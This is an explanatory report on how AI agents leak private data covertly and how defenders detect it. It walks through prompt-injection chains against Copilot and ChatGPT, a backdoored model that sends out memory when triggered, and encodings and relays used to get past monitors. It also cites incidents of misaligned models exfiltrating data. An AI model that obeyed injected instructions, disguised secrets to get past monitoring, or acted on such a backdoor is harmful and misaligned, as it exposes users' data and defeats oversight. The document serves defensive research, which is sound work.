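# Detecting covert data exfiltration by AI agents that disguise what they send

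## What is covert data exfiltration by an AI agent?

Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to a party not entitled to it. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as web requests, file access or code execution, and it exfiltrates data when one of those actions sends private data to such a party. The exfiltration is covert when the agent disguises the data so that a defender who searches for it in everything the agent sends finds no match.

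Attackers were disguising stolen data long before AI agents existed. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, records that network intruders often compress or encrypt stolen data before removing it, and may send it in pieces small enough to stay below an alarm threshold. With an AI agent, nobody has to install malicious software to get the data out, because the agent already has access to the data and an internet connection, follows plain-language instructions, and can often encode the data without help.

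### One extra request

A working definition of an agent is that it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, checks that text for a tool call, which is a passage in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context (all the text given to the model for its next step) and runs the model again, until the task is done. Egress is anything that leaves the system the defender controls while the agent works, including web requests, messages and files.

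For example, a user might ask an assistant with an API key in its context to summarize a web page. An API key works like a password for programs, so whoever presents it can use the service it belongs to.

1. The harness gives the model the user's request, together with the operator's instructions and the key, which the assistant needs for some other task.
2. The harness fetches the page, either because the model calls for it or automatically, and adds the page's text to the context.
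3. Somewhere in that text, perhaps in a description field that browsers do not display, the page's author has placed an instruction to send the key to a certain server.
4. The model follows the instruction and writes a tool call for a second web request, with the key inside the address.
5. The harness sends the request. The server logs the address, as web servers routinely do, and the attacker reads the key in the log.
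6. The model writes a perfectly good summary, and the user reads it.

Step 3 is a prompt injection, which is text within content an agent reads that the agent follows as if its user had written it. It works because the model receives the user's words and the page's words as one sequence and cannot reliably rank instructions by their source. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make such a theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The assistant in the example meets all three, as does almost any agent useful for office work.

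Step 5 works because requesting a web address sends the server any data written into that address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the request need not look like a visit to a site, since loading an embedded image or previewing a link in the background is enough to put the private value in someone else's log.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, built nearly this situation at eBay and ran it 480 times. Their agent used a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and always had the same task of summarising a page. They varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the page came directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one piece or in four. In 423 runs (88%), a request reached the attacker's server, and in 95% of these successful attacks the agent's final answer gave no sign of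 it. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

The 88% figure is weak evidence about current commercial agents. As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, their setup favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view in the context, the operator's instructions were minimal, and the format for tool calls was spelled out. They also tested only one small model. Larger models might resist some of the injected instructions, or might obey them more faithfully because they follow instructions better in general. The 95% figure probably generalises better, because an agent's summary and its web request are separate outputs, and the summary need not mention the request. Half of the configurations involved no attempt to hide the key in the traffic, and in those cases the user missed the leak only because they were reading the summary.

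### Plain, encoded, encrypted, hidden

A defender who reads the requests can catch that kind of leak with a text search, and an attacker who expects the search will try to defeat it. Obfuscation is the general name for any transformation of data, whether encoding, encryption, splitting or rewording, that stops a search for the original from matching. Suppose the key is the made-up string KEY-12345. The end of the web address could then look like any of these:

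- plain: `data=KEY-12345`
- encoded: `data=S0VZLTEyMzQ1`
- encrypted: `data=ec59bb75a23d8579e4`

The encoded line uses Base64, which rewrites every three bytes as four characters from a fixed 64-character alphabet. A search for KEY-12345 fails on it, but decoding requires no secret, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse it immediately. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which presents an attack that uses a web-safe variant of Base64, describes the encoding as light obfuscation that gives no cryptographic confidentiality. The difficulty for defenders is guessing which encoding was used, because there are many and an agent can apply one on top of another.

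The encrypted line combines the nine bytes of the key with nine random bytes that only sender and receiver know. Without those random bytes every nine-character string is an equally likely original, so no amount of decoding will bring the key back. MITRE's *Archive Collected Data* (2020) lists this use of encryption among standard techniques, as a way to make theft less conspicuous to a defender who inspects the traffic. What remains visible is that a random-looking string went to a particular server. That is weak evidence, since web addresses are full of random-looking session numbers and tracking codes. (The encryption that protects nearly all web traffic in transit is a separate matter. It hides a request from observers on the network, while the harness that sends the request still has it in clear text.)

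Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content, so a reader sees no odd string of characters and has no reason to suspect a message is there. The agent might write its summary so that the first letters of successive sentences spell the secret, or choose between "big" and "large" according to an agreed code. This method is harder for the attacker, who has to share the code with the agent and then get to see the text.

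### Who causes the leak

In the running example, an attacker misleads an honest agent through a web page. The attacker controls only that page and has no access to the model or the user's machine. Lan and colleagues liken the agent to a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing it. This threat model gives the defender two advantages. The malicious instruction is present in the context, where a detector can look for it, and the attacker is limited to disguises that the model will carry out correctly when instructed. For example, when the page asked for the secret in four pieces, the success rate of directly delivered attacks fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, though stronger models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

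Someone may also have tampered with the model or a tool in advance. A backdoored model has a trained-in behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. When triggered, the one in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* queries the stored memory of earlier conversations for the user's name, location and contact details, as a helpful assistant might, then encodes them and sends them out in a request that looks like a routine search query. *MalTool* (2026) covers malicious tools, which can forward whatever the agent passes to them, save it in a local file for later collection, or read and send files such as the agent's memory and the user's credentials. When the tool is malicious, the model may have behaved correctly throughout, and a detector that examines only the model would then find nothing wrong.

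The remaining case is an agent that exceeds its instructions without anyone having misled or corrupted it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, includes this possibility among the risks it asks about and gives the example of models that satisfy a goal in unintended ways. Several incidents in 2026 were of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes an intrusion at another company to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. With such an agent, a defender has no injected text to find and no altered file to compare with the original.

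NIST groups poisoned training data with prompt injection, as attacks by an adversary, and classifies deliberate backdoors separately. For detection, it seems more useful to classify leaks by whether their cause arrives during the task or was already in the system, which puts poisoned data with backdoors.

### Where a detector can stand

Between the key in the context and the line in the attacker's log there are five places to put a detector.

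| Position | What a detector there can observe | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | The activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to each word | Anything a corrupt tool does by itself |
| At the tool call | The tool's name and arguments in clear text, before the harness acts, next to what the user asked for | The meaning of an encrypted argument |
| Along the data flow | Whether private data influences what reaches an exit | Influence that passes through the model's own rewording |
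| On the network | Destination, size and timing of every request, including those a tool makes unprompted | The contents, unless the defender can decrypt the traffic |
| At the secret itself | Any appearance or use of a planted false secret | A leak that takes only real data |

Taint tracking marks private data at its source and follows the mark through a program to see whether it reaches an exit. Differential analysis looks for the same leak from outside the program, by running the system again with only the private data changed and checking whether what it sends changes too. This comparison is harder with agents because of non-determinism, which is variation between runs that has causes other than the change under test. A defender watching the network can also enforce an allowlist, a list of destinations or addresses the agent may contact, with all others blocked. A canary token is a planted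 false secret. An attempt to log in with it shows that somebody has taken it, however it was disguised when it was sent.

The least familiar thing to observe is the model's activations, its internal state as it runs. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents under pressure to encode sensitive data covertly, across eight models and nine families of encoding that ranged from Base64 to acrostics and chains of synonyms. In all of them, encoding left a similar trace in the activations. The trace also differed depending on whether the model was about to encode the data itself or have a tool do it, and this difference appeared before any encoded text existed. A detector that reads activations could therefore act before there is anything to send. But only someone who runs the model can install one, which excludes most companies that rent a model over the internet.

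Detectors can also work together. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) combines activation readings with a scan of the output for planted secrets and a running total of how much information has leaked.

### Counting a leak in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits. Each random character from a 64-character alphabet therefore contains log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and a random 20-character key contains 20 × 6 = 120 bits. To steal the whole key, an attacker has to get all 120 bits out.

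A channel's capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can carry per use or per unit of time. If a sender can choose among N distinguishable signals each time, and the receiver never misreads one, the capacity is log₂ N bits per use. Suppose the assistant may fetch any of 1,024 pages on a single approved site, and the attacker can see which pages it fetches. Each fetch then carries up to 10 bits, and twelve fetches deliver the whole key. Each of the twelve addresses belongs to a real page, and none contains any part of the key. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The timing of requests can also serve as one. The assistant will also fetch pages for legitimate reasons, and this noise means that signals have to be repeated, which lowers the capacity but not to zero. Computer scientists have long studied how to close such channels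 altogether, which they call the confinement problem.

The tally in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* works as a budget. At each turn, the monitor estimates how much has leaked and adds it to a total. When the total reaches 90% of the budget, the monitor removes suspicious words from the output, and at 100% it blocks the output. The test conversations run to 20 turns, with about six small leaks in each. A budget should help here because small leaks can add up to the limit even if none is large enough to trigger an alarm alone. Unlike the ceiling of 10 bits per fetch in the example above, which holds whatever the agent does, the total is an estimate and can be wrong. It is likely to be too low if the agent uses a disguise the monitor does not recognise.

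### Why most alarms are false

Most detectors give each request or session a score and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold set by the defender. A lower threshold catches more leaks but also flags more harmless cases. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen leak above a randomly chosen harmless case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 126 scenarios of agents leaking data, Revankar and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.918 for their activation monitor and 0.518, barely better than guessing, for a detector that read only the output.

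Whether an AUC of 0.918 is good enough to use depends on how rare leaks are, which AUC does not measure. Suppose a company's agents make a million web requests a day, 10 of which are leaks, and a detector catches 90% of leaks with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would catch 9 of the 10 leaks, but it would also flag 1% of the other 999,990 requests, or about 10,000. Someone would have to review about 10,009 alarms to find 9 real leaks, or roughly one in 1,100.

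The general formula for the share of alarms that are true, called precision, is

precision = (p × T) / (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

where p is the share of cases that are leaks, T the share of leaks caught and F the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, F decides nearly everything. Catching all 10 leaks instead of 9 would add one true alarm to the pile. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would shrink the pile to about 19, nearly half of them real.

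In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about break-ins to computer networks, also with a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and he expected security officers to learn to ignore such a system. His figures were assumptions, but later measurements also show that very few alerts are true. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts had correctly matched their rule but had a legitimate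 business explanation, so better pattern-matching would not have removed them.

Detectors built for agents can also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in eleven published evaluations, far more than any company would expect. They then tested their own detectors on records of agents' tool calls, with attacks in 2% of sessions. One detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Another, with an AUC of 0.936, had about three times the precision, but three quarters of its alerts were still false. Precision for the 0.879 detector ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance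 on another.

A 2% rate of leaks is much higher than 10 in a million. At 2%, about two in three of the imaginary detector's alarms would be true. One way to improve its results is therefore to make leaks less rare among the requests it has to judge. If a simple rule, such as a list of addresses already known to be public, could clear 99% of the company's requests without clearing any leaks, the detector would face 10,000 requests and produce 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, few enough for one analyst to read in a day.

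It is hard to demonstrate that a detector almost never fires on harmless traffic. Lan and colleagues found no false positives in 120 harmless runs, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%. Their count also relied on knowing which server belonged to the attacker, which a defender usually does not know. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* uses 1,000 harmless prompts, so even zero false positives could not rule out a rate of 0.3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless cases in a row without an alarm.

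## How do agents come to leak data, and how is it disguised?

Leaked data travels inside something that an agent, or the software around it, might send anyway. This carrier determines who receives the data first and which detectors could detect it. In the product flaws researchers have published so far, the carrier is usually a web address.

### Addresses that load by themselves

A web address can end in query parameters, which are labelled values after a question mark, such as `?page=2`. An agent with a browsing tool can send data by putting it in the parameters of an address it visits. A chat assistant without a browsing tool can do the same if the program that displays its answers also loads images. The assistant writes an image address containing private data, and when the user's browser tries to fetch the image, it sends the data in the request. The harness has no tool call to inspect,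 because the model only wrote an answer.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions, has had this problem repeatedly. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email from outside the company, which the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email as relevant and followed its instructions to write the most sensitive item in the context into an image address. The email covered many office topics, so many questions would cause Copilot to retrieve it.

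Several of Microsoft's defences stood in the way:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. The email read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so it passed.
- Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed some of the less common ways of writing a link.
- The Copilot web page allowed browsers to load images only from approved domains. One of them belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that fetches any address it receives. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

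Microsoft fixed the flaw and, according to Ravia, confirmed that it had affected no customers.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports a similar chain from a year later, which needed one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Copilot's search page accepted a query in its own web address and treated it as an instruction. The attacker used the query to make Copilot find an email and put its title, which often contains a login code, into an image address, with underscores in place of spaces. Copilot neutralised images in its answers only after it had finished writing, and by then the browser had loaded the image. Bing's search-by-image feature relayed the data, since it fetches any image address it receives. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it.

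The team that found EchoLeak then found three more attack chains, none of which needed a click. Simonovich (2026) disclosed them in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. One of them again used an image in Copilot's answer to send data through Bing's servers to the attacker. In the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Antipov (2026) points out its resemblance to SearchLeak. Microsoft closed this route on 15 November, five months after Varonis published a very similar one.

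Relays are a serious problem for network monitoring. A company watching its own traffic would have seen an employee's browser contact Bing, which is routine. Relays are also hard to eliminate one at a time. The list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025 has more than two dozen entries and already included Bing and Teams. Varonis recommends checking such lists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. That seems right, though few customers can check Microsoft's list.

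### Saved files and link previews

The next ReLeak chain needed no browser. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the attacker's email induced Copilot to save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers contacted the link's address when they processed the saved file in the background. According to Antipov, in the researchers' tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. A monitor that stops when the session ends would miss the leak, and so would one on the company's network. The remaining way to catch it was to inspect the file as Copilot saved it. Microsoft patched this chain on 11 November.

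Link previews in chat apps leak data in much the same way. For example, when someone posts a link in Slack, its servers usually request the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link whose address contains private data, that request sends the data to the linked site before anyone clicks.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2025 with a connector from Anthropic that let agents post to Slack. Anthropic had retired the connector and left it unpatched. Operators can remove the problem by turning off previews for messages that an agent posts, which has little downside.

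### Tool arguments and code

Most tool arguments, including web addresses, can carry data. An agent can put a secret in the body of an email, the title of a calendar invitation, a search query or a file name. Whoever runs the tool or can read what it produces can then see the secret.

The last ReLeak chain used code, the most flexible kind of argument. Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and had a program send confidential data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and patched it on 17 September.

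Neither Antipov nor Faisal reports that the program encrypted anything, but it could have. A program can encrypt data properly, without the mistakes a model might make. An agent that can run code with network access is therefore much harder to catch by inspecting content than one that can only write addresses.

The team reported all three chains to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so the Bing route stayed open for at least 87 days after the report. Other AI agents helped to find the flaws by generating test cases and analysing Copilot's refusals. Such agents presumably make it easier for attackers to find flaws too.

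### Domain names, invisible characters and the choice of words

Before a program contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. The lookup passes from server to server until it reaches one responsible for that domain. Whoever owns example.com can therefore read lookups of any name ending in example.com, so an agent can send the owner data by putting it at the front of the name. A firewall that blocks web connections to unknown sites may still let the lookup through.

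Each part of a domain name can be up to 63 characters long. Domain names ignore case, so a sender would typically use an alphabet of 32 symbols, each encoding 5 bits. A random 120-bit key then takes 24 characters and fits into a single lookup. Rehberger showed in 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could leak data through DNS lookups because it ran certain network diagnostic commands without asking the user first. Anthropic removed those commands from the pre-approved list.

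Invisible characters can hide data in ordinary text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that mirror the basic letters, digits and punctuation marks, but most programs don't display them. An agent can add a 20-character key to a sentence as 20 invisible characters, and anyone who gets a copy of the text from an email, a public post or a link can recover the key. In 2024, Rehberger used this method to hide private data in a normal-looking link in Copilot's answer. The user still had to click the link for the data to leak, and Microsoft later fixed the flaw. Software can detect the hidden characters much more easily than people can, because it only has to check the character numbers.

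Hiding data in the choice of words takes far more text. A choice between two synonyms conveys at most one bit, so the 120-bit key needs at least 120 choices, which would probably take several emails. An attacker who can fit the whole key into one image address has no reason to hide it in word choices, and none of the Copilot attacks used this method.

### A model trained to leak

All the Copilot attacks misled a model that nobody had tampered with. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the attacker instead trains an open model to leak data and offers it for download as a specialist assistant for a profession. The backdoor's trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words from that field, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" in a question about live streaming. The words can appear anywhere in the question, so users set off the backdoor just by asking about their work.

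For each trigger, the researchers generated 2,500 training examples in which the model encodes the stored memory in Base64url, sends it out inside an apparent search request, and then answers the question helpfully. They mixed in harmless examples that lacked the trigger words so that the model would behave normally without them. A trained model can also place the leaking request next to a genuine search in the same batch of tool calls.

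The researchers tested three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in three subject areas: streaming, dementia care and AI coursework. They asked each configuration 1,000 triggering questions in a sandbox with invented user data. The models read the memory and then contacted the attacker's server in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases. Their scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who checked only quality would not notice a problem.

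The backdoor also misfired occasionally. On 5,000 general questions, versions with a one-word trigger activated about 1% of the time, and those with longer triggers 0.1% to 0.3% of the time. A cautious buyer could test for these misfires. At a rate of 0.1%, asking 3,000 unrelated questions gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. But the buyer would have to record every tool call and recognise the odd request among the normal ones, and an attacker could probably train the rate lower.

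Filters against prompt injection did not help, because they examined the text coming back from searches while the stolen data went out in the request. The attacker's server could also reply with relevant-looking text that steered the conversation towards details the attacker did not yet have. Between 81% and 87% of these replies got past the ranking and filtering steps.

The paper estimates that five turns of conversation would yield about 7.8 of the 10 items in a user's profile if the user cooperated fully, and 0.8 if the chance of the conversation continuing usefully was only 25% per turn. These estimates are calculated from the single-turn rates and look shaky, because the formula as printed gives between 5 and 6.5 items for the cooperative user. The activation rates are much better evidence, since the researchers measured them directly.

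### How often a web page can induce a leak

How readily an untampered model leaks data depends heavily on how the attacker words the request. In *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), an agent was given a made-up secret token, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted server, and a web page to summarise. It made a single decision, either to post data somewhere or to finish. Each test used a clean and a poisoned version of the page, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the token on the poisoned page but not on the clean one. The tools recorded the agent's attempted actions without carrying them out.

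Ten attacks asked for the secret fairly openly. In another group of eight, one attack was similarly open and served as the baseline. The other seven reworded it to present the same transfer as a routine technical step or to make the destination look trustworthy.

| Model | Leaks, openly worded attacks | Leaks, reworded family |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| qwen2.5:7b | 10% | 62.5% |
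| llama3.1:8b | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| gemma2:9b | 22% | 86.2% |
| mistral:7b | 26% | 27.5% |

On two of the reworded attacks, gpt-4o leaked data in all 20 trials. It would have received a perfect score on a benchmark with only the openly worded attacks.

The averages in the right-hand column reflect the choice of wordings more than the models. When Rahman and Kim paraphrased one effective attack five times, the success rate against gpt-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who tried three of these paraphrases would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. But 13 entirely new pretexts they wrote by hand failed in all 130 trials. Finding a page that works seems to be difficult, but an attacker who has one can easily vary it.

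The rule against disclosure made little difference. gpt-4o leaked on 31.9% of the reworded attacks with the rule and 38.1% without it, a smaller gap than the one between two runs of an identical setup. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model mistook the injected instruction for part of its task, rather than being persuaded to abandon a refusal. A broader rule that forbade sending the token "in any form" stopped the leaks, but when the rule listed specific behaviours without that phrase, gpt-4o leaked on 48.8% of attacks.

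Rahman and Kim also measured how well simple disguises work. In their attacks, they asked gpt-4o to send the token either in plain form or with one of five alterations, such as reversing it or writing it in Base64. With no guard in place, 56.7% of the attempts succeeded. A guard that searched for the token reduced this only to 50%, because it stopped only the plain version. A better guard, which first undid the expected alterations, stopped them all. They then tried ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The guard had not been written to reverse it, and it got through in every trial. When asked directly to encode the token, gpt-4o produced five of six standard encodings without error.

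Detectors that checked the incoming page did better in this study. A second model, used only to check pages for instructions to send or encode a secret, flagged all 80 reworded pages it was given and no clean ones. It had a description of the behaviour to look for, so this is close to a best case. Blocking every destination except the trusted server worked regardless of encoding, as did splitting the agent so that the part reading the page never held the secret.

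Rahman and Kim also tried four of their attack pages on the ChatGPT product, and none of the 48 valid trials leaked. This is encouraging, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%. The result is also hard to compare with those from the API, the interface through which developers use the bare model. The agent in the API tests had a tool for posting data, while ChatGPT could leak the token only in its reply. The product may also have used a different model, a filter on web pages or stricter instructions, and the test could not separate these explanations.

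The API results are also dated, since gpt-4o came out in 2024 and the other five models are small. ReLeak is better evidence of how a current product holds up against skilled attackers. Copilot also had filters against prompt injection, and all three chains got past them. This doesn't give a success rate, but it suggests that a product can resist a fixed set of attack pages and still fail against a team that keeps adjusting its approach.

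### Mostly plain text and simple encoding

The disguises in these cases are crude. EchoLeak sent readable text, and SearchLeak changed only the spaces. The backdoored model and ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent, both used forms of Base64. ZombieAgent, a later attack on ChatGPT, came closer to real concealment by spelling out data through its choice of addresses prepared in advance. So far, only laboratory experiments such as *MIRAGE* have hidden messages in the wording of normal text.

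The Copilot attacks hid the data's route well. The data left through Microsoft's own servers, sometimes minutes after the conversation, and EchoLeak's email included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source. But a plain text search of the image addresses before the browser loaded them would have caught EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

A text search may not be enough to detect future leaks. Researchers who demonstrate a flaw have no reason to encrypt the data if nothing checks the content, and the ROT13 result suggests that an attacker can switch to an unexpected encoding by adding one sentence to the instructions.

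All of these attacks were also demonstrations. Cato, the company behind ReLeak, knew of no affected customers when it published, and Varonis describes no victims of SearchLeak. This is only mildly reassuring, because when Microsoft's servers make the request, the customer has little evidence to find.

Criminals have stolen data through agents' tools with equally simple methods. In September 2025 Koi Security, a security company, found that postmark-mcp, a tool agents use to send email, had begun secretly copying every message to an outsider, without encoding it. A month earlier, attackers had slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular package for software developers. The code prompted AI programming agents on the victims' machines to search for files likely to contain secrets, then encoded the results in Base64 more than once and uploaded them to public pages on GitHub, a site for sharing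 code.

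## How did mobile-app researchers find leaks that apps had encoded or encrypted?

In the 2010s, mobile-app researchers faced much the same problem that AI agents pose now. An app could read private data and sent many requests over the internet that might contain the data in disguise. The data was usually a number that identifies the phone, such as the Android ID, which advertising companies use to recognise one person across many apps. Detectors that searched for the number or tracked it through the app often lost it once the app had encoded or encrypted it. Researchers had more success when they ran the app again with a different number and checked whether its requests changed, which didn't require decoding them.

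### An Android ID in several wrappings

Many developers earn money from free apps by adding an advertising library, which is ready-made code that fetches and displays ads. Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues (2017), in *Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis*, took apart the library of a company called InMobi, at the time the fourth most popular on Android. To report the Android ID, the library went through five steps:

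1. It computed the ID's SHA-1 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint with no direct way back to the original.
2. It combined the hash with a new random key using XOR, which flips each bit of the hash where the key has a 1.
3. It wrote the result in Base64 and put it in a text record with some other values.
4. It encrypted the record with RSA. The app contained only the public key, which encrypts. Decryption needs a private key, which stays with the recipient.
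5. It wrote the encrypted record in Base64 and sent it off together with the random key from step 2.

InMobi could undo everything except the hash, which it didn't need to undo because the same phone always produces the same hash. Anyone else who read the request saw a long, random-looking string that changed every time.

A disguise like this does not prove bad intent, and Continella and colleagues write that they can only speculate about the motive. They suggest that fines give developers a reason to hide what they collect, and the US Federal Trade Commission had penalised InMobi $4 million for tracking people's locations without their knowledge. But encryption also protects users from eavesdroppers, and InMobi disclosed in its privacy policy what data it collected.

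### Why the earlier detectors missed it

FlowDroid, a tool from 2014, does static taint tracking. It reads an app's code without running it and reports a leak if data marked as private could reach a function that sends data over the network. This can cover code that a short test might never run. But InMobi's library obtained the Android ID by reflection, which means it looked up the function by name while the app was running. A tool that only reads the code may not recognise such a call. It may also miss code that the app downloads later, and native code, which developers compile directly for the phone's processor.

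TaintDroid, from 2010, is a modified version of Android that tracks data while the app runs, so it can follow data through a call that FlowDroid would not recognise. However, it lost track of data once it was hashed, and InMobi's library hashed the ID before doing anything else to it.

An app can also remove the mark without any cryptography. For example, it can check each digit of an identifier and, if the digit is 7, add a new 7 to a string that starts empty, doing the same for every other digit. The finished string equals the identifier, but the app never copied a digit, so a tracker that follows copies and calculations leaves the string unmarked. A stricter tracker could mark everything the app writes after a decision based on private data, but it would also mark a great deal of harmless data and raise false alarms. Taint trackers already had some trouble with false alarms because they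 save time by approximating how data moves.

TaintDroid was also hard to use outside a laboratory, since people had to replace their phone's operating system. *Haystack* (Razaghpanah, Vallina-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) avoided this by inspecting apps' traffic instead of the apps themselves. Android lets one app route the traffic of all the others through itself, a feature meant for virtual private networks. The Haystack app used this feature to examine each request on the phone before forwarding it. If the user agreed, it also installed a certificate that let it decrypt ordinary web traffic. It decompressed and decoded the traffic, then searched it for private values. It read those values from the phone, as *Tracking the Trackers* (2016) explains, so it could search only for data that Android allowed it to read.

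A search like this can find a Base64 copy of the Android ID, or even its SHA-1 hash, because a detector can compute both strings in advance. It cannot find InMobi's version, because the random key changes the string each time. Rahman and Kim's guard had a similar weakness, since it undid only the encodings someone had anticipated and missed ROT13. Razaghpanah and colleagues acknowledged that apps could evade Haystack by using obfuscation or encryption it did not support, and they expected an arms race. Haystack also could not decrypt traffic from apps that accept only their own server's certificate.

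Ren, Rao and colleagues (2015) built *ReCon* to detect leaks without knowing the private value. The system splits a request into words at the punctuation marks and records which words are present. It then applies a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from examples, with a separate tree for each combination of destination and operating system. For the advertising company AppLovin, the tree needed only one question, which was whether the request contained the label `idfa`. Requests with that label also contained the phone's advertising ID. To locate the private value within a request, ReCon calculates what fraction of the requests containing each label are leaks, and treats the label as suspicious if the fraction is above 0.2.

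The decision trees classified more than 99% of held-out test requests correctly. The researchers had created the examples by putting distinctive names, passwords and other data on test phones and searching the traffic for them, so the 99% applies only to leaks that a search can find. InMobi's encrypted record always came after the label `u-id-map`. A decision tree could easily have learned to use that label to detect the leak if anyone had known to mark those requests as leaks.

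Ren and colleagues believed that obfuscation was rare, based on a comparison with taint-tracking tools. Those tools also miss disguised data, though for different reasons, so the estimate was probably too low.

### Changing the ID and running the app again

Researchers can use differential analysis to find a leak without knowing how, or how many times, the app encoded or encrypted the data. If an app sends `id=39979edb58` when the phone has one serial number and `id=bae6a29c9b` when it has another, and nothing else has changed, then the serial number influences the request.

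Privacy Oracle applied this idea to Windows programs in 2008. It restored the computer to an identical state before each run. That was not enough for phone apps a decade later, because most of the variation came from network traffic. Apps put the time, random session numbers and freshly encrypted text into their requests, so the requests changed on every run whether or not the private data did. When Continella and colleagues tried the simple comparison on 100 popular apps, about 82% still had unexplained variation no matter how many times the run was repeated.

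The Agrigento system handles this by finding where each varying value comes from. It runs on a phone with extra software that intercepts the app's calls to Android and records or replaces the results.

| What varies between runs | What Agrigento does about it |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Supplies the same sequence in every run |
| Random identifiers that Android generates | Records each one and replaces it with a label wherever it appears in the traffic |
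| Dates and times | Records them in the first run and replays them in later runs |
| Free memory and storage | Always returns the same figures |
| Encrypted text | Records the text before and after encryption, and puts the original back into the traffic |
| Identifiers assigned by a server | Ignores a value if a server sent it to the app earlier |
| The path taken through the app | Repeats the run and combines the results |

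Two of these measures together defeat InMobi's disguise. When the phone supplies the same random numbers each time, the library generates the same XOR key in every run. Agrigento also records what goes into the encryption function, so it has the text record before RSA encryption. The disguised ID in that record then stays the same from run to run until somebody changes the Android ID, so Agrigento can detect the leak without reversing the hash or decrypting anything.

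An analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Agrigento installs the app and runs it for ten minutes, while a program called Monkey produces taps and swipes. Monkey starts from a fixed seed, so it repeats nearly the same actions in every run.
2. It cleans the recorded traffic with the measures in the table and stores it as a tree. The top level contains the domains the app contacted, the next level the paths on each domain, and the levels below them the labels and values in each request.
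3. It repeats the run and adds anything new to the tree. The baseline is finished when K runs in a row have produced no unexplained difference, or when the number of runs reaches a maximum.
4. It changes the private data, such as the Android ID or the phone's location, and runs the app once more.
5. It compares each request from this final run with the tree. If a value is missing from the tree, it finds the most similar value in the same position and isolates the part that differs.
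6. It discards differences that came from a server, gives the others a score in bits, and reports them as possible leaks.

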